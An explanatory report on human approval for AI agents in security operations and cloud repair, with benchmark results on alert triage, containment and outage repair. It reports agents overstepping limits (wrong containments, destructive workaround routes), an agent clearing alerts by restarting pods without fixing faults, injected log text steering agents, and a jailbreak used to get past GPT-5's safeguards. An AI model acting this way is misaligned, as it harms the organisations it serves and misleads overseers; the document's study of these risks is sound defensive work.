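Revoking one employee's sign-in session interrupts that employee for a minute, but revoking everyone's can interrupt an entire company, including the help desk and the analysts handling the attack. Security Boulevard therefore treats revoking a single session as a good candidate for automation but recommends requiring approval before revoking sessions across the organisation, making broad changes to network segmentation, or replacing passwords or keys that core systems use. It doesn't recommend banning agents from these actions, and a ban would be hard to defend because cutting off part of a network is sometimes the only way to stop an attack.

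Some narrow changes have a similarly wide effect. In Security Boulevard's example, an agent detects suspicious activity on an administrator account, disables the account and isolates two machines. The account turns out to belong to software on which the company's revenue depends, so the response causes an outage. Disabling that one account affected every system that used it. Security Boulevard therefore also recommends requiring approval before an agent disables privileged accounts used in production.

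Changes of this kind can also remove the access needed to reverse them. If the agent blocks the network segment that contains the sign-in server, the person who needs to undo the block may be unable to sign in. Before approving such a change, a reviewer should know which account and connection would still work afterwards. One solution is an emergency account outside the normal sign-in system, provided the agent has no access to it.

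### Production systems and safety equipment

The six agencies ask for approval of system resets, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice on restorations and rollbacks. Requiring approval is easy to justify for deleting a production system. If a housekeeping agent mistakes the live web shop for an abandoned test copy, waiting for an answer costs one more night of hosting fees, while deleting the shop's resource group could ruin the business. Least privilege effectively bans this deletion, because it gives the agent no rights in production.

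Restoring a system is a harder case because the shop loses orders every hour it is offline. But a restored copy lacks recent orders and may bring back the weakness that let the intruder in. Automated repairs can also overwrite evidence that investigators, lawyers or insurers need, according to Security Boulevard. The agent can save time by building and checking the restored shop alongside the damaged one, so that a person has to approve only the switch. This keeps the damaged system as evidence and lets the team switch back, if its tests have shown that the switch works in both directions.

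Stopping safety-related equipment can injure people. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly with eight other agencies, covers AI in the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Marcus Fowler, chief executive of the security company Darktrace Federal, told SC Media (*CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*) that the guidance encourages caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions, because they are unpredictable and hard to explain. As he describes it, the guidance does not ban this use.

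A ban on agents isolating industrial controllers would be justified. Suppose an agent sees unusual traffic from the controller of a cooling pump in a chemical plant and isolates the controller, as it would a laptop. The pump may stop, or it may keep running while the operators lose sight of the temperature. A SOC analyst approving the request at 02:00 could not predict which would happen any better than the agent could. The decision should be left to the plant's operators and to emergency systems with fixed, tested rules, and the agent should only tell them what it found.

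### Payments and disclosures

A company may never recover money transferred to a criminal, and it can't take back what a recipient has learned from a document. Suppose an attacker sends new bank details from a supplier's compromised mailbox, and an agent updates the record and pays an $80,000 invoice. Each step looks routine. The agencies' guidance calls for a person to approve high-impact actions like this in advance, and gives outbound network traffic as an example.

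The approver needs information beyond the agent's own account. For a change of bank details, this could mean calling the supplier on a number already on file. For an email, the approval screen should show the full text, the actual recipients and every attachment, because a summary such as "reply to supplier about pricing" could hide the company's confidential price comparison. A payment that arrives a day late rarely costs much, so there is usually time for these checks.

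A task divided among several agents still needs a responsible person. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, several agents make an error while collaborating on a task such as approving payments, and investigators struggle to work out which agent or design choice caused it. Some payments may still be safe to automate, such as a fixed monthly fee to a known account. The policy decision point would have to check the payee, the amount and the monthly total, and the agent would have to lack permission to edit the list of payees.

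### Ransomware spreads while a request waits

Requiring approval delays the response to an attack, and attackers now work faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes attack software that uses language models to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA has dealt with numerous such incidents in US government bodies and critical infrastructure, though it did not say how many. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that the company's research found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Roth observes that deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

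Elastic sells security software, and an average of eight minutes doesn't show how long a typical attacker needs to do serious damage. But ransomware can encrypt a lot of data in an hour. If delay at the payment server would cost $4 million instead of $400,000, the threshold falls from 56% to 11%. The same evidence, at 32%, then justifies disconnecting the server immediately, and a rule that always requires approval would cost more.

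This is a good argument for automating containment, but it doesn't apply to most of the other operations. Deleting a backup, erasing a log or paying an invoice doesn't stop ransomware. An agent also doesn't need to change its own permissions during an attack if its owner has granted the right ones beforehand. The argument applies mainly to disconnecting production systems and large parts of a network.

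For those operations, the organisation can shorten the wait. CISA advises organisations to designate people with the authority to contain attacks and to rehearse their response plans. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also reports a call for advance authorisation. An analyst who can disconnect the payment server without waking an executive might need five minutes instead of an hour. In the example, if losses grow evenly and an hour's delay costs $400,000, a five-minute wait costs about $33,000, which raises the threshold for acting without a person to about 94%.

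An organisation could also give the agent a smaller, time-limited version of the action. If the $500,000 is the cost of a five-hour outage, again growing evenly, disconnecting the server for fifteen minutes would cost $25,000. With D at $400,000, the threshold falls to about 6%. A person then has fifteen minutes to extend the isolation or end it. The first minutes may cost more, since staff have to sort out payments that were in progress. An intruder also returns if nobody responds before the isolation expires.

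The server's owner could authorise isolating it in advance under specific conditions, such as when it starts encrypting files in bulk. This may not satisfy the six agencies' demand for prior human approval of high-impact actions, because the owner has approved a rule without seeing the individual case. Advance approval is defensible if the conditions are hard to mistake and the isolation is short.

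### Harmless steps can add up to a harmful one

Approval rules usually apply to single actions, but harm can come from a sequence. The six agencies warn that agents may combine tools or actions in unexpected ways and turn small errors into major problems. Suppose a web shop runs on twelve servers and can lose any one of them without customers noticing. An agent that restarts one suspicious server does no harm. But if the same false alarm fires on all twelve, the agent can take down the shop by restarting them one after another, even though each restart was allowed.

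A copilot can also leak data through a series of routine steps. It may read the customer list, save a summary in a project folder, and later share that folder with a supplier. The earlier steps become harmful only when the folder is shared.

Rate limits help protect the servers. Security Boulevard notes that an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in minutes, and recommends limiting its actions per hour. A limit of two restarts an hour would leave ten servers running while someone investigates. A better rule would check the outcome, for example by refusing any restart that would leave fewer than eight servers running. This would also stop an agent that restarts servers slowly enough to stay within the hourly limit.

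Rate limits don't prevent the leak, because one sharing command is enough to cause it. The policy decision point has to track what the agent has read and where it has put the results. It could require approval for any external sharing once a task has accessed customer data. This will also stop some harmless sharing, and it fails if a second agent shares the folder without inheriting the restriction.

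Software can also pause an agent whose behaviour changes. The six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies' 'Most Dangerous Insider Threat,' Experts Warn* reports that the security company Appgate is developing a kill switch to quarantine agents that behave abnormally. Pausing an agent that writes reports does very little harm, so even weak evidence meets the threshold for pausing it. Pausing one that is containing an attack does more harm, so an analyst has to be ready to take over.

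### Reversibility depends on the environment

Whether a command can be undone depends on the situation. Disabling a payroll program's account for an hour is harmless on most days, but on the last day of the month it might stop the program from paying staff. Re-enabling the account doesn't undo the missed payments. A list that labels "disable account" as reversible will therefore sometimes be wrong.

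An organisation should therefore classify each action together with its target and circumstances. An entry should read "disable a staff account outside the payroll group" rather than just "disable account". Any unclassified combination should count as irreversible. Security Boulevard suggests restricting agents to non-production systems or to assets with a particular tag, which makes such rules easy to enforce but dependent on correct tags.

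Classifications also go out of date. An engineer might connect a test server to the live payment system for a demonstration and forget to change its label. The test for reversibility therefore has to be recent, and someone has to repeat it after significant changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. By that standard, an owner who doesn't know whether an action is reversible should not let the agent take it alone.

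### A list of forbidden actions is never complete

Forbidding an agent to delete the customer database doesn't protect the data if the agent can still overwrite every record with blanks, shorten the retention period to one day, delete the encryption key or remove the resource group that contains the database. An agent could take one of these routes without bad intentions. If its task is to reduce storage costs and the delete command fails, it may treat another command that frees the space as a reasonable solution.

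With a permitted list, the policy decision point allows only the listed actions and refuses everything else, including methods that nobody thought of. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio recommended the same approach for network access to an audience of US officials and contractors: authorise connections to specific data sources and block all others. The six agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, alongside deny lists and other hard constraints.

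A list of permitted actions fails when an entry is too broad. "May run commands in the cloud command-line tool", for example, would also allow deletion, sharing and changes to permissions. The agencies also warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give agents more access than intended. A useful entry for the SOC's agent would name the action, the targets and the limits, such as "isolate one device that the asset register lists as a staff workstation, for at most four hours, up to five per incident and twenty per day across all incidents".

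The best response to a new kind of attack may not be on the permitted list, and the agent will then have to pass its proposal to a person while the attack continues. A SOC can reduce these delays by reviewing refused requests every week and permitting the narrow ones that analysts keep approving. It should also keep a short forbidden list for operations such as deleting backups or changing the agent's own permissions. That list can't cover everything, but it still blocks those operations if an administrator adds "manage storage" to the permitted list by mistake.

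## Experiments on alert triage and containment

How much an organisation can let an agent do alone depends on how often the agent is wrong. Researchers measure this error rate by giving agents alerts with known causes. Most of these experiments test only triage, and few let the agent contain an attack and then check whether it chose the right target.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a triage test called ALERT-BENCH. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from an enterprise network through a live SIEM, which raised alerts on both a multi-stage attack and ordinary work. The agent receives one alert and must search the SIEM for other evidence before it closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The main test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

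The team compared five common ways of organising a model's investigation. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search tools. The table's missed-alert numbers for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from other figures in the paper.

| Approach | How it reaches a decision | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) |
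| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), at about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification missed the most attacks and used more than 33,000 tokens per alert.

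### Why the agents closed real attacks

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. For example, an agent investigating a failed request to a web server might search for other activity from the same address but pick the wrong hour. The SIEM returns nothing, so the agent concludes that the request was isolated and closes the alert. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

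This habit is hard to notice because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. Those 211 are about a third of all 602 misses, so empty searches can't explain every miss. They may not have caused all 211 either, since an alert with few related records may be hard to judge by any method.

One comparison suggests that failed searches caused some of the missed attacks. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. They judged the evidence about equally well when they had it, but ReAct more often found none.

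Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of these 95 cases it had found no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine tended to add false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification tended to miss attacks, catching 67 instead of 121. Missing an attack is much more serious than raising a false alarm, although an overall accuracy score would count both errors the same.

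The agents also failed to investigate more carefully before closing an alert than before escalating it. Four of the five approaches found fewer records before closing an alert, even though an analyst would review the escalated alerts anyway.

Most of the misses were avoidable with the evidence available. All five approaches missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, but at least one approach caught each of the other 199. A SOC could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them flagged it. This would have reduced misses to 11.6% of attack alerts, but it would also have produced 143 false alarms and required five investigations per alert.

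### How AIDA reaches a decision

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these failures. It divides an investigation among four roles. A language model plays the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge, and an ordinary program serves as the Executor. All four share a record that they can add to but not overwrite.

The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The Executor runs them and records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run, so that a failed search doesn't look like a lack of evidence. The Strategist must then classify the alert as an attack or harmless and cite the entries that support its verdict.

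The Adversary receives this verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for entries that contradict the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it. The Judge then either decides the case or starts another round of searches, up to three rounds in total. It can escalate the alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity, and can close it only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or after an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it.

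In one of the team's examples, the SIEM recorded seven successful logins to an employee's mail account within three minutes, all from the same internal address. The Strategist attributed the logins to a script and classified them as an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed or external logins, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

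AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1% of all attacks) in the 1,247 alerts and escalated 18.4% of the alerts to analysts. None of the five approaches escalated as many, but 18% of the alerts in this test were attacks, so a perfect system would have escalated almost as many as AIDA. Only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false alarms. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents on average, or roughly $1,100 for 10,000 alerts.

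The debate between the roles seems to contribute less to catching attacks than the design suggests. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, each time correctly closing a harmless alert. The later roles therefore reduced false alarms from 43 to 12, but they caught none of the seven attacks that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the tokens, but it raised five false alarms compared with the full system's one.

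The Strategist's instructions may explain much of the improvement. They tell the model that closing an alert about a real attack is the worse mistake, and that it should try different searches if the first ones find little. They also tell it that the alert is often the only evidence of a scan. A SOC could add such instructions to a simple agent and measure the effect before adopting three roles.

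### Nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning

The advice about scans suits this benchmark unusually well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from software that probed a web server for hidden folders or weaknesses in WordPress, a system for managing websites. Three more came from a scan for other services, and only two came from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains an administrator's rights. The team also developed AIDA's prompts on 170 alerts from the same scenario, which it excluded from the test.

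A much simpler filter would have beaten AIDA on this test. Two of the SIEM's detection rules, both for failed web requests, produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing everything else would have missed only five attacks and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have written this filter without knowing the answers, and it would fail in a company whose customers often mistype web addresses. But it shows that an agent can score well on this test without being good at telling attacks from harmless activity that looks similar.

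AIDA was right to close the 433 alerts for successful mail logins, the largest group of harmless alerts. But an intruder with a stolen password also logs in successfully. The main test has no such case, so it can't show whether AIDA would recognise the intruder.

Outside the two kinds of web scanning, AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts: all three service scans and one of the two privilege escalations. A SOC would care more about the missed escalation than about a hundred failed web requests. But two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate for escalations usefully, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

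The miss rate also counts alerts rather than attacks. The search for hidden folders alone produced 126 alerts, and any one of them might have led an analyst to discover the whole sweep. An agent that misses 40% of such alerts therefore doesn't necessarily miss 40% of attacks. But if a step triggers only one alert, wrongly closing it can let the intruder go undetected.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second scenario, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence.

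The choice of model mattered at least as much as the structure. On the 300-alert subset, AIDA performed as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, it caught only 5 of the 54 attacks. An organisation that changes its agent's model therefore has to repeat its tests.

### A wrong closure leaves no trace

A SOC may never review the alerts an agent closes, so judging the agent only by its escalations is misleading. According to the paper's figures, Direct-Prompt escalated 135 alerts in the main test, and all but one were real. Analysts who saw only those escalations would have been very pleased with the agent, but it had also closed 91 attack alerts.

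A SOC can find such errors by having analysts reopen a random sample of closed alerts. About 8% of Direct-Prompt's closures were attacks, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly have included at least one. With AIDA the share was about 0.7%, so an analyst would have to review around 430 closures to have a 95% chance of finding an attack. Checking a better agent therefore requires a larger sample, and finding no attacks in a few dozen closures gives little reassurance.

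Whether automatic closure is worth the risk depends on how common attacks are and how much a missed one costs. Suppose that 1% of alerts are real attacks, that each missed attack costs $20,000, and that both systems keep the error rates they had in the test. Out of 10,000 alerts, AIDA would close about three that were real attacks, and Direct-Prompt about 40. The expected loss per closed alert would be about $6 with AIDA and $81 with Direct-Prompt. If an analyst can reliably check a closure for $10, checking would save money with Direct-Prompt but not with AIDA.

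The error rates are the weakest part of this calculation, because they come mostly from web scans. If a SOC has checked many closures of one type of alert, such as a routine antivirus update, it could reasonably let an agent close alerts of that type and keep a person involved in alerts about privilege escalation. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

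### Tests that hand the agent the evidence

Miss rates were much lower in other triage experiments, partly because the task was easier. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, a benchmark whose triage part contains 135 alerts, each with a recording of the relevant network traffic. The agent has to analyse the recording but doesn't have to find it. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in the other.

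These results can't be compared directly with ALERT-BENCH, because the models, attacks and tasks all differ. But SIABench rules out failed searches for evidence in the wider network, which contributed to many of the misses in ALERT-BENCH. The first set also draws on a collection that stores harmless and malicious traffic in separate recordings, so an agent could get the answer right by noticing any attack in the file, without working out whether the alert was part of it.

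The second set contains only five real attacks. Each of the four models in the triage test missed one, including GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The models differed in how they handled the 30 false alarms. GPT-5 recognised all of them, while GPT-4o-mini mistook 16 for real attacks.

The other part of SIABench tests deeper investigation, with 229 questions about what the attacker did in 25 incidents from public training platforms for security analysts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the 11 models tested, answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 did so in 5. Incomplete answers can undermine containment, because an agent that finds and isolates only four of the five machines an intruder controls leaves the intruder in control of the fifth.

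The type of failure changed as the models improved. GPT-4o gave up on about 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 failed less often overall, but a larger share of its failures were confident wrong answers. A SOC can easily route a case to an analyst when the agent gives up, but a confident wrong answer doesn't show that the case needs review.

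Two details make the results harder to apply to a working SOC. GPT-5's safeguards blocked some of the tasks, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safeguards, to complete the test. An organisation that uses the model without a jailbreak might see more refusals. The training incidents also have published solutions, which may have been in the models' training data. As a check, the team reworded the material and added newer challenges, on which GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from about 71% on the benchmark to 60% on newer challenges, and GPT-4o's fell from 58% to 37%. The team sees little sign that the models had memorised answers, but either memorisation or harder questions could explain the drop.

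### A perfect score on one attack

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system that gives the model less freedom. A fixed query first summarises the network events around an alert. A first model call then selects further searches, mostly from a short menu, and ordinary software runs them within set limits. A second call summarises the results, and a third either returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or starts one more round.

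The researchers invented a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and paired it with two half-hour periods of logs from the same web server, only one of which contained an attack. They ran the system 100 times on each period with each of four models. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack in all 100 runs but called the attack-free period uncertain in all 100. Used for automatic triage, it would have passed every case to an analyst and saved no work on false alarms. Claude 3 Haiku recognised the attack in 94 runs and correctly cleared the attack-free period in 89.

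GPT-5-mini was consistent across the hundred runs, but they all tested the same noisy attack, which included 286 failed logins for one user. The runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model would miss other attacks. Even if it had judged six different alerts correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

The study's comparison also slightly overstates the system's advantage. Without the additional searches, none of the four models called the attack malicious. The text describes these failures as benign verdicts, but the results table lists most of them as "uncertain". That was a sensible answer, since the models had only a vague alert and a traffic summary. The experiment shows that a model judges better after seeing relevant logs, and that software can restrict a model's searches without making the model useless. The option to answer "uncertain"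 is also worth copying. Only two of the 400 runs on the quiet period wrongly reported an attack.

### Production alerts and the rules behind them

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a system of AI agents on alerts from working SOCs, which are more realistic than data from a staged attack. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security. One agent assigns each alert to a workflow, such as the one for unusual logins. Other agents collect the evidence that the workflow requires, and a final agent decides whether the alert needs action.

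The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a system finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. A score of 1 is perfect. For alerts that needed action, CORTEX scored 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, more than three times as long as the single agent.

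The CORTEX paper reports that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but it calculates this rate from alerts that the system judged to need no action. Taken literally, this would be the share of closed alerts that did need action, so it would measure missed cases rather than false alarms. The paper doesn't report a separate miss rate or the number of alerts in the test, so its results can't show whether CORTEX can safely close alerts on its own.

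Several of the workflows are also close to fixed rules. One marks a file-access alert as needing action if its risk score is above 1,000. Another marks a malicious-code alert as needing action only if an administrator ran the code. Because the accounts clerk isn't an administrator, malicious code on the clerk's laptop would need no action under that rule, unless another workflow caught it. An agent can apply such a policy perfectly and still leave the intruder in place. Where the policy is this simple, a SOAR playbook could apply it more cheaply and predictably than a language model.

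### When agents can isolate machines

In the triage experiments, the agent's task ends when it gives a verdict. In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), the agent can also isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account, and it is scored on its actions rather than its written report. The simulated attack begins with a phishing email. The intruder then uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches valuable data and tries to steal it. The agent has 15 steps to investigate and respond while the attack advances.

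Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. In the table, a wrong containment means the agent took at least one containment action against a harmless target during the episode. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes with any containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
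| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Barnes reports that each model took a little over four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones, so about 30% of its actions were wrong. The 83% figure for GPT-5.2 is therefore not the share of its actions that were wrong. An agent that disconnects a company's payment server still causes an outage, even if it also isolates the compromised laptop.

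Barnes considers Sonnet better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer before acting and made a wrong containment in fewer episodes. Sonnet first acted at step 10.6 on average, compared with step 4.1 for GPT-5.2. But much of Sonnet's advantage comes from acting less often. In 15 of the 40 episodes it contained nothing, although a real attack was under way, and the score does not penalize this. Sonnet made at least one wrong containment in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, about the same as DeepSeek.

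An action that is right 70% of the time would easily pass the threshold for isolating a workstation in the earlier cost example. But every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, while most alerts in a SOC are harmless, so the test doesn't show how often the models would isolate a machine when nothing is wrong. It also counts wrongly blocking a domain and wrongly isolating a server as equal mistakes, whatever their blast radius.

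The models often acted without checking their target. Depending on the model, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had retrieved trustworthy evidence about the target machine, domain or user. A policy decision point could enforce this check by blocking the isolation of any machine for which the agent hasn't retrieved such evidence. This rule would have blocked roughly half of the actions in the experiment, but Barnes doesn't report how many of those were mistakes.

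The logs and emails in the simulation also contained prompt injections. Crude commands to ignore the rules rarely worked, but text that resembled ordinary security information influenced the agent's actions in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker could use such text to make the SOC's agent disconnect a healthy server.

Forty episodes are enough to distinguish the highest and lowest rates but not to estimate them precisely. At 95% confidence, the share of episodes with a wrong containment is between 68% and 91% for GPT-5.2, and between 31% and 60% for Sonnet. Barnes didn't test human analysts on the same episodes, so the results don't show whether a person with 15 steps and the same logs would have chosen better targets.

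The instructions listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act. During development, Barnes found that the models took containment actions less often when the evidence lacked realistic details about its origin. Agents may therefore be more cautious in an artificial test than in a working SOC, so it makes sense to test them in shadow mode on the organisation's own alerts.

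The results cover only models available in January 2026. More capable models may choose their targets better, but an organisation would have to test this before relying on it. Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding correct containment and penalising mistakes, but it still made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes.

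## Experiments on cloud repair and configuration

An agent that repairs a cloud service has to find a fault among dozens of connected components, then change one of them while customers keep using the others, whereas an agent that contains an attack often has only one machine or account to switch off. Researchers test repair agents by deliberately breaking small working clouds. Most of these tests measure whether the service recovers, and few check what else the agent changed.

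### How researchers break a test cloud

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. Each problem begins with a healthy application, such as a hotel booking site, made up of many small services. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running cloud applications, starts these services in units called pods and replaces pods that stop. A traffic generator simulates customer requests. The agent can query logs and performance figures, and it can change the system through Kubernetes' command-line tool.

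A separate program then injects a fault. In one problem, it gives a service the wrong network port, so requests to that service fail. In another, failed requests trigger so many retries that the application stays overloaded after the original disturbance has passed. Clark and colleagues inject causes rather than symptoms because, if a tool kept killing the same pod, the only fix would be to stop the tool, and the agent would have nothing to repair. In half of the experiments, they also add noise in the form of brief disturbances that clear up by themselves.

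The agent first submits a diagnosis in plain language. A second language model compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about the component, the fault and the extent of the damage. The diagnosis passes if it scores at least seven out of nine. A human expert agreed with 95 of 100 verdicts. The agent then submits its repair, and ordinary software checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

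The two scores often differ. Stratus, an SRE agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 89% of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of those it had diagnosed wrongly. After a wrong diagnosis, it sometimes noticed that the failure persisted and formed a better theory, and sometimes applied a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. A reviewer who approves a repair because the explanation sounds right therefore hasn't checked whether the repair works, and a successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation was right.

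### Repair scores since early 2025

The first scores were low. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 102 scenarios, and the agents resolved 11.4% of the outages. A later survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), gives 94 scenarios and 13.8%, apparently from an earlier version of the *ITBench* paper. Both figures come from models that are now well over a year old.

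AIOpsLab, another early test, came from Microsoft Research and several universities. It covers four tasks, according to *RIVA* (2026), which used it to test the detection of configuration errors: noticing a failure, locating it, explaining it and repairing it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the agent that Clark and colleagues later tested. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, compared with 6 for the benchmark's own agent.

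STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, but this result overstates its ability to repair faults. In eight problems, the injected fault disappeared when the affected pods restarted, so STRATUS restarted them one by one. Clark and colleagues confirm that a restart loop can clear the alert in 8 of the 18 problems without fixing the defect. In a real cloud, a wrong setting would remain after a restart.

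The newest ITBench scores measure diagnosis, not repair. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, a live leaderboard, the agent reads saved records of an incident and names the components responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%. This score can't be compared with the original 11.4%, and it doesn't show whether an agent can safely make changes to a cloud system.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a newer and stricter test of live repair, ran ten models on 20 faults in an online shop, a business management application and a workplace chat service. After the agent stops, the test keeps traffic running for three minutes, restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only what the task permitted.

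| Test | What counts as a repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench (2025) | The alert clears | 11.4% of outages in the first tests |
| AIOpsLab (2025) | Every service is running | 69.2% for STRATUS with GPT-4o |
| SREGym (2026) | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, without noise |
| Incident-Arena (2026) | The service recovers under traffic, the repair lasts and nothing forbidden changed | 64.3% for the best setting of GPT-6 Astra |

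The tests use different faults, so the fall in the last row doesn't mean that agents got worse. Even the best current model fails about a third of these repairs. Letting the models reason for longer helped little. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

Average scores also hide large differences between faults. In SREGym, the coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems without noise, but only 28% of the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. When the researchers made disk reads fail intermittently, Claude Code and Stratus both blamed the application, and neither suggested examining the disk in any of its three runs. Noise reduced the rate of correct diagnoses by about ten percentage points for three of the four combinations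 of agent and model. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it.

### Security compliance and cloud costs

Cloud governance covers security settings and spending as well as outage repair, and ITBench is one of the few benchmarks that test all three. According to DZone, its outage scenarios come from real incidents in IBM's products, its compliance scenarios from the Center for Internet Security's security requirements, and its cost scenarios from use cases identified by the FinOps Foundation, an organization for cloud cost management.

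Jha and colleagues' agents completed 25.2% of the compliance scenarios and 25.8% of the cost scenarios. The cost figure excludes the detection of unusual spending, where the agents reached an F1 score of 0.35. If their precision and recall were equal, about two in three warnings were wrong and the agents missed about two in three anomalies. An agent that shut down whatever it flagged would regularly stop legitimate work, such as a monthly payroll calculation that looks like a sudden jump in cost.

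These scores are as old as the first outage scores, and later benchmarks have concentrated on outages. Models have probably improved at compliance and cost management since then too, but the progress on outages doesn't show by how much. Failures on these tasks can also be harder to notice. Customers complain within minutes if an agent doesn't repair the web shop, but if it writes a compliance rule that checks only half of the company's storage, the report looks clean and nobody has a reason to look at the other half.

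*Beyond Task Completion* (2025) argues that tests of cloud agents should examine how the agents act as well as what they achieve, because an agent can appear to perform well while violating policy or skipping checks. Such a test would record whether a cleanup agent checked who owned a server before deleting it, even if the deletion was correct.

### A repair that must not make things worse

STRATUS is designed around a rule that Chen and colleagues call Transactional No-Regression, which requires each attempted repair to leave the cloud in no worse condition than before. It divides the work among four agents. The first two detect and diagnose the failure and have read-only access, a third makes changes, and a fourth undoes them.

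To apply the rule, STRATUS needs a number for how bad the situation is. It calculates a severity, μ, from the active alerts (A), the broken service guarantees (V) and the machines that are out of order (L):

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each kind of problem counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. A repair then goes through four steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
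2. The repair agent runs a sequence of at most 20 commands, while a lock keeps the other agents from changing anything.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again.
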